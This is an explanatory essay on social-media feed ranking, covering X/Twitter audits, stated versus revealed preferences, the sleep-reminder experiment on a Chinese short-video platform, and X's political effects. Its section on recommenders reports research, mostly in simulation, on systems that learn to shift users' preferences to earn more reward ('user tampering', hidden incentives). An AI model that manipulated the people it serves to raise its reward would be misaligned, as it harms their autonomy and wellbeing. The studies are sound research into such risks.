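The pattern held when the researchers replaced readers' judgments of the posts with those of GPT-4, a language model, and when they counted only the first five posts in each feed. But the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and they had to consider every post, whereas people normally scroll past many. The ranked feed also included strangers' posts, so some of the difference may come from whose posts the system chose rather than how it ordered them. The answers about political opponents were immediate reactions to single posts,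 so they are compatible with the Facebook experiments, which found no change in attitudes over three months.

### A feed built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues also tried a feed ranked by each person's *stated preferences*, meaning what users say they want to see, as opposed to what they react to. They scored each of the roughly twenty posts that the person had rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no". The ten highest-scoring posts formed the feed, with ties broken at random.

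Posts in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than those Twitter selected, and more happiness. They were also less partisan and contained less political hostility. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing posts by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. After reading, people's opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a more pleasant feed in which more of the posts match their views.

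Part of this could be due to the small pool of posts. Engagement-based ranking had already chosen about half of them, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents left to pick. Random tie-breaking also mattered, because each post could score only 1, 0 or −1 and ties were common. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. A platform could use ties this way to reduce hostility without overruling anybody's stated wishes.

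### Users' values and X's amplification

In September and October 2024, after Twitter had become X, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied how well the feed matched users' values (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). They recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A survey measured how much each person cared about 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, including tradition, caring and security. A language model trained on human judgments then labelled the values expressed in the posts.

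The researchers considered only posts from accounts that the user followed. For each value, they estimated whether expressing it made a post more or less likely to reach the "For You" feed. This avoids the problem of strangers' posts in the 2023 audit. They then compared each user's ordering of the values with the order in which X amplified them, using Spearman's rank correlation, which falls to −1 if one order reverses the other. A made-up example with five values shows how it works:

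| Value | User's order | X's order | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Independence | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Nature | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Tradition | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Security | 5 | 1 | 16 |

The squared differences add up to 24. For *n* values, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1)), which here is 1 − 144 ÷ 120, or −0.2. Two values are in the same place in both orders, but X most amplifies the value this user cares about least.

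The real average was −0.150. For Democrats it was −0.229, a little worse than in the example, and for Republicans it was −0.041, close to no relationship. The accounts people followed matched their values much better, with a correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. So users had chosen sources that broadly suited them, and the ranking picked the less suitable posts from those sources.

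A replication, also registered in advance, found −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans. The mismatch for Democrats therefore looks reliable, while the figure for Republicans is near zero and changes sign between the two studies. In a Fast Company Middle East article, the researchers say the feed promotes content that contradicts the values of both parties' users, but the replication does not support that claim for Republicans.

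An earlier study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), seems to show the opposite. It found that Twitter amplified posts from far-left friends by about 22% for far-left users, with a wide margin of error because only 51 such users took part. But it classified the politics of a post's author, whereas Epstein and colleagues classified the values in the post itself. A left-wing friend's furious post about a border crackdown could therefore count as like-minded based on its author's politics but as a mismatch based on its values.

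People's values are an imperfect guide to what they want to see. Someone who cares deeply about nature may want to see a post in favour of oil drilling to know what the other side is planning. Milli and colleagues asked users directly about each post, which is better evidence of what they want, though measuring values can detect mismatches that users don't notice. Participants in the 2024 study believed that X's amplification slightly matched their values, when on average it conflicted with them.

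### How an angry reply can count as interest

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in how people engaged with the posts. Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 in both parties, but replies did not, with correlations of −0.070 for Democrats and 0.056 for Republicans.

The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop. For example, a Democrat follows a reporter who quotes a Republican senator, and writes an angry reply to the post. The ranking model has no signal that the reply is a protest, and it predicts that this user will reply to similar posts. Because the formula weighs replies much more heavily than likes, those posts move up the feed. The user then sees more of them and replies to some.

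The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions. If that share holds for the 961 labelled reactions, which came from 149 people, the finding about replies rests on roughly 65 replies. The study was also observational, and Epstein and colleagues say that others still need to test the mechanism causally. Stanford HAI, the university institute that partly funded the work, told readers in *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper's figures for likes and reposts, which were the great majority of reactions, indicate the opposite.

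Stronger support for the loop came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded to the study in a post quoted by 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said the component that predicts replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke anger, and that "we were aware that angry replies were causing people to see more". He also said that in July 2026 X multiplied that component's effect by 15 for friends' posts, which cut ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level, but he gave no data for the reduction. In one user's count, reported in *Twitter Thoughts For You*, the share of the first 300 items that came from accounts the user followed rose from 27% to 37%, which is at least consistent with a change in whose posts appear.

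Bier's admission matters in judging whether the hostile feed was manipulation or an accident, because it means X knew about the effect before it changed the weights. He did not say how long X had known. Replies still count heavily. By Mick's reading of the code in early December, a predicted reply between two people who follow each other is worth 20 points, about as much as 28 predicted likes.

The reason the mismatch was worse for Democrats is unclear. Epstein told 404 Media that there may be more right-wing content on X, or that Democrats may be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with. His team found that the posts with the most reactions across X tended to express values closer to those of Republicans, which is consistent with Republicans seeing fewer posts they want to argue with.

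The gap could also arise if Republicans and Democrats behaved the same way. X amplified posts that valued tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and demoted posts about caring and concern for nature. Conservatives tend to rate the amplified values more highly, so a feed that favoured those posts for everybody would suit Republicans better. The audit cannot show whether such posts rose because of other users' reactions or because the company deliberately favoured them.

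### Do people want what they react to?

Engagement-based ranking assumes that people want more of the kind of post they react to. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour *revealed preferences* and have usually trusted them more than stated ones, because a survey answer commits the person to nothing, may not predict what they do next, and may be an attempt to look respectable. Data on behaviour is also plentiful, while few users ever fill in a survey or press "show less".

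The audits partly support this view. The likes and reposts in the 2024 data matched people's values, and the ranked feed in 2023 did slightly better than the chronological one when users rated all the posts together. The formula also doesn't treat every reaction as approval, since a predicted "not interested" lowers a post's score. In an earlier version of their paper, Milli and colleagues raised the possibility that people may want divisive material even on reflection. Their re-ranking partly supports this, because attacks on users' opponents remained when users chose the posts.

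Still, Twitter users preferred the political posts in a simple list of recent posts to those in a feed built from reactions, which suggests that reactions don't reliably show what people want.

A defender of engagement-based ranking could reply that the survey measured how people like to see themselves. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) found a difference between what people said they wanted and what they engaged with in all but four of 38 eligible young American adults. The 20 they went on to interview said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. These findings don't show whether stated preferences or behaviour should count for more, since behaviour could better reflect what people want.

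In an experiment reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, people's immediate choices were sincere but a poor guide to whether they valued the service. Some participants received recommendations based on what they actually wanted, and others based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the "actual" recommendations and enjoyed them more, but those who received the "ideal" ones felt better off afterwards, considered their time better spent, and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again.

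Revealed preferences can conflict, because returning to a service is also behaviour, and what someone clicks tonight may differ from what keeps them on the platform next year. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. If so, a company that ranks mainly by quick reactions serves its users badly and perhaps harms its own long-term business. Managers may do it anyway, because quick reactions are easier to measure and advertising revenue depends on the time people spend.

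Some reactions seem to be better evidence than others of what people want to see. A like or a repost is fair evidence that someone wants similar posts, but a reply to a political post is poor evidence unless the system can distinguish agreement from anger. The audits did not isolate viewing time or reading to the end, which Musk's planned models are meant to predict. Finishing a long post takes more commitment than pausing on one, but people also finish posts that make them angry.

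## Recommenders that learn to change their users' preferences

What people see can change their tastes, which we overlook if we ask only whether a feed gives them what they want. A recommender system that is rewarded over weeks or months may get more reward by changing its users' tastes than by serving the tastes they already have. Simulated recommenders have learned to do this. The evidence from live platforms is much weaker, and the most striking experimental result has a simpler explanation.

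### Planning ahead

A ranker that predicts only the user's next reaction is *myopic*. *Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error to collect the most total reward over a sequence of decisions. The master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) illustrates the difference with Pac-Man. Eating a power pellet earns few points, but it lets the player eat the ghosts, which are worth many. A system that maximises its total score will learn to head for the pellet.

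Engineers usually describe such a task as a *Markov decision process*, which has five parts. For a feed, they might be:

- **State:** what the system has on record at this moment, such as the user's recent clicks.
- **Action:** the item it recommends.
- **Transition probabilities:** how likely each possible next state is, given the current state and the action.
- **Reward:** a number for the result, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
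- **Discount factor:** a number between 0 and 1, written γ, that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier. Training searches for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

reward₀ + γ × reward₁ + γ² × reward₂ + …

When γ is 0, the system considers only the immediate reward, and when γ is near 1, it weights distant rewards almost as much as immediate ones. The sum does not distinguish clicks the system got by finding a good item from clicks it got by first changing the user's preferences.

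### A 20-step example

Suppose a system makes 20 recommendations to one user, choosing between two topics each time, and counts all rewards equally. The probability that the user engages with topic A stays at 0.5. For topic B, the probability starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.05 each time the system shows that topic, up to 0.9.

| Recommendations so far | Expected total, always A | Expected total, always B |
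|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.15 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 15.25 |

A myopic system shows A every time, because 0.5 is higher than 0.4. A system that plans more than five steps ahead does better by showing B. The first two showings of B get a worse result than A would, but they make the user easier to please later. The calculation does not depend on what topic B is, so it could be cookery or conspiracy theories.

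Engineers could discourage this by subtracting a penalty at each step, equal to λ times the distance between B's current probability and its starting value of 0.4. If the system always shows B, these distances add up to 7.25, so its total becomes 15.25 − 7.25λ. If it always shows A, B's probability stays at 0.4 and the total is still 10. Always showing A therefore earns more once λ exceeds 5.25 ÷ 7.25, or about 0.72. No mixture of the two topics beats the better of these plans, so above that value the system does best by not changing the user's preferences.

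A short horizon does not reliably protect users from this kind of change. If the myopic system happened to show B three times, perhaps while testing new material, B's probability would reach 0.55 and the system would show B from then on. The user would change just as much, even though the system never gave anything up to cause the change.

A long horizon can help a recommender avoid clickbait, which gets clicks today but later erodes users' trust in the platform. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives this example. A recommender learns to avoid clickbait only if its objective includes the later losses, and this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But the paper also proves, for a simple class of cases, that if a changed user yields more reward on average than the unchanged user ever could, changing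 the user is always the best policy over a long enough horizon.

### Hidden incentives

A training process can also favour changing users when each model looks only one step ahead. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a system that a company judges by how well it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because it gets better at predicting or because users become easier to predict. They call the incentive to change users "hidden" when training does not lead the system to act on it, and "revealed" when it does.

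They built a simple game to test which training methods reveal such incentives. At each step, a learner either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. The researchers trained the learners to maximize only the current reward, so a learner that behaves as intended always defects.

Models nearly always passed the test under ordinary training but often failed it under population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that cooperated a moment ago scores well now, so the method keeps and duplicates it, even though no copy looks ahead.

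Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing an article made a type of user more interested in similar articles, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and sped up changes in the users' interests and in the mix of users. Once accuracy passed 60%, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The researchers had built the changes into the simulation, so the result shows only that the training method can speed them up.

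They also tried to remedy this by repeatedly moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple game but failed in the news simulation.

Companies do something similar when they run several rankers on different groups of users for a month and keep whichever produces the most engagement. If a ranker makes people more predictable or drives away those who are hard to please, the trial will favor it for doing so, even if its model predicts only the next click.

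### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study systems that plan ahead. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the photographs. The system's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Any realistic model therefore needs a variable for interests the system cannot observe.

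They add this variable to a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. One path runs from a recommendation to the recorded clicks and then to the reward, which is how the designers intend the system to earn it. Another runs from a recommendation to the user's hidden interests, then to later clicks and later rewards. If changing those interests raises the expected reward, a capable learner can discover the second path. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering*.

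The diagram shows only that a system could learn to tamper with its users. To determine whether a system has learned to do so, the paper compares its policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things in the same state, the system is exploiting user tampering.

The test used five simulated users, each of whom received 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Research had found that seeing opponents' views can harden people's own, so each time users saw an article from the other side, the simulation raised their chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to 75%. The learner used Q-learning, which estimates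 the total future reward of each action in each state.

With left-wing users, the trained system followed a pattern:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it showed left-wing articles to a user who had become much likelier to click on them.

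The system treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right reversed. It showed mostly centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it had no way to polarise. It used the same strategy on four kinds of user that were not in its training data.

The second step is the important one, because the system gives up clicks to change the user, as it does in the first two showings of topic B. But it gained little by doing so. A simple policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whatever had worked best, got about as many clicks overall. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since training repeatedly produced the harmful policy when a less harmful one worked about as well. The result could also reassure a company, which might lose little by ruling out the harmful policy. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the simple policy's random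 phase also polarised users by accident.

The larger doubt is whether real people would respond as the simulated users did. The simulation contained one way of making people click more, and the learner found it. When Nyhan and colleagues changed Facebook's ranking in 2020, participants saw more content from the opposing side but did not become measurably more polarised. Simulated users are also passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to protect their opinions, and finds conditions under which recommendations have no direct long-run effect on those opinions.

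Sparr simulates an operator who wants to change people's politics and designs the rewards to do so. The influence would be deliberate rather than a by-product of seeking engagement. Sparr states that the thesis does not show that this happens now, or even that current methods would allow it.

### Predicting and penalising shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for companies to estimate how a new recommender will change users' preferences before releasing it. The researchers train a model on records of what users saw and chose, to infer each user's current preferences and predict how those preferences will change. They then run the new recommender on this model instead of on people. If the predicted preferences move too far from what the researchers call "safe shifts", they penalise the recommender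 and train it again.

They use two versions of a safe shift. In one, the user's initial preferences stay the same. The other, which they call a natural shift, is the change that would occur if the user got random recommendations. They measure distance from a safe shift by how much the chosen items would have engaged the user if the user's preferences had stayed the same or shifted naturally.

Carroll and colleagues tested this entirely on simulated users, representing each user's tastes as a point on a circle. All the users started near the same point. In two regions of the circle, users chose more predictably, so a recommender could score higher with them. The table gives total scores over a session for systems trained directly on these users.

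| | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value to the user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value to naturally shifted preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement by pushing users towards one of the predictable regions, where they chose items they would earlier have found worthless. The myopic system pushed them the same way, but less strongly. The penalty largely prevented the shift. It also worked on a recommender trained with the learned model of users, which matters because a real company could never observe preferences directly.

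Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but in their table engagement falls by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. When training used the learned model, engagement fell by about 14%. Few companies would voluntarily accept either loss. Carroll and colleagues also say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways.

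### Which changes are illegitimate?

Penalizing preference shifts requires a standard for telling bad changes from good ones. A person's preferences shift when they come to love jazz through a streaming service, and also when they come to believe a conspiracy theory. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test would flag both changes if the system had planned the sequence of recommendations.

Using initial preferences as the standard locks users into them. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would enjoy them if a recommender converted him. If the system scores each recommendation by Bob's preferences at the time, converting him raises its total score within three steps. If it scores them all by his initial preferences, it leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he joins, the system will keep him one, and will steer him back if he ever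 changes his mind. Most people come to a new recommender with tastes that older ones helped to form.

Using natural shifts as a baseline allows for some change in users' preferences, but a random feed is an odd model of natural change because it reflects whatever the platform happens to hold. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation, random recommendations also shifted users' preferences, in roughly the opposite direction from the engagement-seeking systems. The researchers intended random recommendations to approximate the behavior of a user who could see everything and choose freely, which nobody can observe.

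In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that both standards ignore what the user thinks of the change. They would judge the change by the user's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences. For example, a person may enjoy a film but wish they did not. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that gradually changed this taste would be helping. They suggest that a system could tell users how an item might change them and ask permission first, much as film classifications warn audiences about a film's content.

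They also raise the main objection, which is that a recommender could first influence a user's meta-preferences and then change the user's preferences with the user's approval. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a system could shift them.

Asking people afterwards has the same weakness. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a course of events by whether the person endorses it from the standpoint of their later preferences. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper describes a case that is difficult for this view. Alice asks an AI assistant to keep her eating healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does, and she ends up eating badly but feeling content. She now approves of the outcome, though it would have horrified her when she made the request. *Beyond Preferences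 in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that when people's values change, rather than their knowledge, the new preferences are in no sense better informed than the old ones.

Carroll and colleagues consider a rule under which a system may influence someone only if every self that person might become would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. The rule is safe, but in cases like Bob's the only policy it allows is doing nothing. They compare eight standards, including this one, and find that each either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be useful.

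Engineers may not need a perfect standard, though. Measuring distance from a baseline is a reasonable way to detect when a new ranker shifts users' preferences unusually far. It doesn't measure whether users are glad of the change, so the next step would be to ask them, preferably both before and after.

### Live systems and the sleep reminders

Platforms do use objectives that go beyond the next click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards now in use on several parts of Pinterest. They cover deeper engagement during a visit and the adoption of new uses beyond a person's established interests. In trials they improved engagement and retention. The system is thus rewarded for broadening what people do on the site, which many users may welcome. But the rewards enter the ranking as extra predictions, which is far from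 an agent planning a sequence of posts to change somebody. Full reinforcement learning is harder to adopt. *RecoMind* (2025), which proposes a way to do it, describes the switch as costly and risky for existing industrial systems.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence of how a live recommender and its users change together. It analyses an experiment that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 to encourage people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. The boost stopped for each user as soon as one clip had appeared, so it changed at most one of the 400 or so videos in a typical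 day's feed.

The researchers compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the boosted group spent 2.18% more time on the app and 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. These are intention-to-treat effects, averaged over the whole group, although only 18% of it received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. If the reminders caused the whole difference, the people who saw one because of the boost nearly doubled their night use. That is a surprisingly large effect for one short clip and needs replication. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

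Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the platform had been showing some users too little celebrity entertainment. It had little chance to discover the error, because people cannot react to videos they never see. The reminders led to new reactions, which the ranker used to update its estimates of these users' interests. Their feeds then included more about games, anime and other subjects popular with celebrity fans, and less about books, cars and current affairs. The effect on celebrity recommendations was largest for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of such material, presumably because their reactions gave the system the most new information.

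The evidence is partly against another explanation, that the clips worked as advertisements for celebrities. People became more likely to watch what the platform recommended on almost all subjects, including those that had little to do with celebrities. They also did not watch more live streams, which the short-video ranker does not control. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out that the clips made people like the platform more in general.

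All of this could happen without a plan to change anyone. The platform's staff chose the clips and the boost, and they were trying to reduce night use. The ranker, as the paper describes it, scores each video by weighted predictions of viewing time, likes and shares, much as X does. Use rose in the first week, so the ranker did not give up early engagement to gain more later. On the researchers' account, the users' tastes need not have changed. In the 20-step example, this would be as if the user had always liked topic B and the system's estimate of 0.4 had been wrong. The system then showed topic B by accident, which corrected the estimate, and ordinary feedback led it to show more of the topic.

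An outside observer would struggle to tell whether a recommender has corrected its estimate of a user's preferences or changed the preferences themselves, because in both cases the feed drifts towards B and engagement rises. But a system that had learned to change preferences should also show some users material they were unlikely to react to, mainly where this made those users more rewarding later, and should do so more the further ahead it counted rewards. A platform could test for this by training two rankers that differ only in how far ahead they count rewards, and comparing what each shows to similar users in their first weeks.

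## X's feed, political opinions and the owner's influence

The clearest evidence that a live feed can change political opinions comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2023. Gauthier and colleagues found that seven weeks with the ranked feed made some users' views more conservative. The experiment could not test the common assumption that X's owner, Elon Musk, wanted the feed to have this effect, and the evidence about his intentions is much weaker than the evidence for the effect.

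### Two experiments in one

In 2023 X let its users choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could run an experiment without X's cooperation by paying people to stay on one setting. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 6,043 of them completed a first survey. The researchers then told each person to use either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random with equal odds, regardless of which they had used before. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on that feed and returning for a second survey about seven weeks later, and 4,965 completed the second survey.

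This amounted to two experiments. The first tested the effect of switching the algorithm on, among 1,206 people who already used the chronological feed. Of these, 580 switched to the ranked feed and 626 did not. The second tested the effect of switching it off, among 3,759 people who already used the ranked feed. Of these, 1,841 switched to the chronological feed and 1,918 did not. The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020 had tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off.

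The table gives the differences in percentage points between those who switched and those who stayed. The 95% confidence interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Switched on | 95% confidence interval | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | 0.7 to 8.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | 0.8 to 10.2 | −1.0 |
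| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | 1.8 to 13.0 | −0.8 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 | −1.6 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | 0.5 to 7.0 | +0.2 |

Switching off the ranked feed had no statistically significant effects. The Republican issues included inflation, immigration and crime. About 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed were critical of the criminal investigations into Trump, compared with 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed.

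The intervals are wide, so the true effect on policy priorities could be anywhere from less than one point to nearly nine. A survey with many questions will also produce a few significant results by chance. To guard against this, the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21), a small shift that chance would rarely produce.

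People's opinions on the issues of that summer changed, but neither switch measurably changed which party they identified with or how coldly they felt towards their opponents (affective polarization), and these two estimates were precise. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to shift in a few weeks. Most of the change in opinions came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

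### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

The difference between the two comparisons is probably not due to chance, though the fact that only one is significant doesn't establish this. If switching the algorithm off undid the effect of switching it on, the index should have fallen by about 0.12 standard deviations, but it rose by 0.017. By a rough calculation from the published figures, chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

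To find an explanation, the researchers looked at what the two feeds contained. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under each setting, and the researchers used a language model, Llama 3, to label the posts.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
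| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, as one might expect when 46% of the participants were Democrats and 21% were Republicans. Ranking added more conservative posts than liberal ones, but its largest effect was to cut the share of posts from news organisations by more than half, in favour of posts from entertainers and activists.

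The proposed mechanism is that people follow some of the new accounts they see in the ranked feed and keep following them after the algorithm is turned off. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. The researchers also checked what these people's chronological feeds would now contain, since that feed depends only on whom a user follows. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

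Following a few new accounts can greatly change what a user sees in the chronological feed. Suppose a woman follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day, and the ranked feed leads her to follow two activists who each post 25 times a day. If she then returns to the chronological feed, a third of the posts in it will come from the two activists. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years may have followed dozens of such accounts, and switching off the algorithm removes none of them. This could help explain why the chronological feed had no measurable political effect on Facebook users.

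One step in this account, that people keep their new follows after leaving the ranked feed, is an inference. The experiment did not switch anyone to the ranked feed and then back to the chronological one, although Timothy Graham of Queensland University of Technology, describing the study in February 2026, wrote that users kept their new follows after switching back. The evidence that follows persist comes from long-standing users of the ranked feed, who followed much the same kinds of account after seven weeks without it. New follows probably persist too, since few people regularly prune the list of accounts they follow, but nobody has tested this.

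### How far the result reaches

The ranked feed is the default on X, and the people whose opinions changed came from the 24% who had chosen the chronological one instead. This group was slightly older than the others, more likely to have been to college, and more likely to use X for serious news. Giving extra weight to participants who resembled the other group did not change the results. But weighting can only correct for traits the researchers measured, and people who reject the default may react differently to it, perhaps because they like to control what they see.

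The study also does not measure the effect on new users, who normally start with the ranked feed. The effect could be larger for those who follow almost nobody, because the algorithm supplies nearly everything they see, or smaller, because they care less about politics.

The researchers relied on most participants to report their own compliance, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those with the browser extension, which recorded the actual setting, the figure was 89%, but people willing to install it were probably more conscientious than the rest. The reported effects are intention-to-treat effects, so poor compliance would make them too small. Dropouts are a more awkward problem because they could bias the results in either direction. People asked to change feeds were slightly more likely to leave the study than those asked to keep theirs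 (22.7% against 20.9%), though the researchers' checks suggest that this does not explain the findings.

The study also covers only one platform in one country over one summer. X has since replaced the whole ranking model, so the 2023 figures may not hold for today's feed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), several outside academics praised the experiment's rigour but warned against assuming that X pushes people to the right elsewhere. Where the liveliest accounts are on the left, the same kind of ranking might push people to the left.

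Like the Facebook experiments, this one compared individuals and so could miss changes in the debate as a whole. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulated such changes with a model fitted to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. When every simulated user had a chronological feed, they spread their attention over more sources, and the audiences of different camps overlapped more. The model reproduced the real separation between audiences only moderately well, so the result shows how a collective effect might arise but is weak evidence of its size.

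### Ways a feed can lean without an order from the owner

The 2023 data show that X's algorithmic feed leaned right compared with the chronological one, but this could have several causes. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the change in opinions may be a by-product of ranking for attention. He thinks the algorithm promotes engaging political posts, which happened to be more conservative in the United States in 2023.

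Several details support him. Posts in the ranked feed had on average nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed. Ranking also raised the shares of liberal and conservative activists by about 3 percentage points each, which would be unexpected if the feed were built to help conservatives. Huszár and colleagues found a similar lean in most of the countries they studied in 2020, before Musk owned the company.

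None of this rules out a small deliberate preference on top of the ordinary ranking. Conservative activists started from a lower base, so their share grew by a third while that of liberal activists grew by a quarter. Either engagement or a modest bonus hidden in the ranker could produce that difference.

An owner can also tilt a feed without changing its ranking formula. As Graham and Andrejevic (2024) point out, X under Musk became more congenial to figures on the right, including some the company had previously banned for spreading harmful and false information. A ranking system that learns from users' reactions will reflect which users are on the platform. Twitter's 2023 code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts. If conservatives were more likely to subscribe, that rule would have favoured them even though it did not take politics into account. Whether such a tilt is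 deliberate depends on whether the owner foresaw and wanted its political effect.

### The Super Bowl boost

The best evidence that Musk has personally had the ranking changed concerns his own posts. In February 2023, he and President Joe Biden posted in support of the same Super Bowl team. Biden's post received nearly 29 million views and Musk's about 9.1 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which draws on interviews and internal documents, reports that Musk flew back to California that night to question his staff, that about 80 people worked on the problem, and that his deputies had told engineers they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix it.

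Musk may have had a genuine complaint. By some internal estimates, his posts were appearing only about half as often as they should have. Engineers also suspected that his posts were reaching fewer people because many users had blocked or muted him.

Platformer reports that by Monday afternoon the software was exempting Musk's posts from its quality filters and from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed, and was boosting them by a factor of 1,000. In the earlier worked example, the same boost would give the puppy photograph more than 400 times the score of the jibe that outranked it. Staff called the change a "power user multiplier", but it applied only to Musk. People who opened the app found a dozen or more of his posts, whether or not they followed him. The company later reduced the factor but did not immediately remove the boost.

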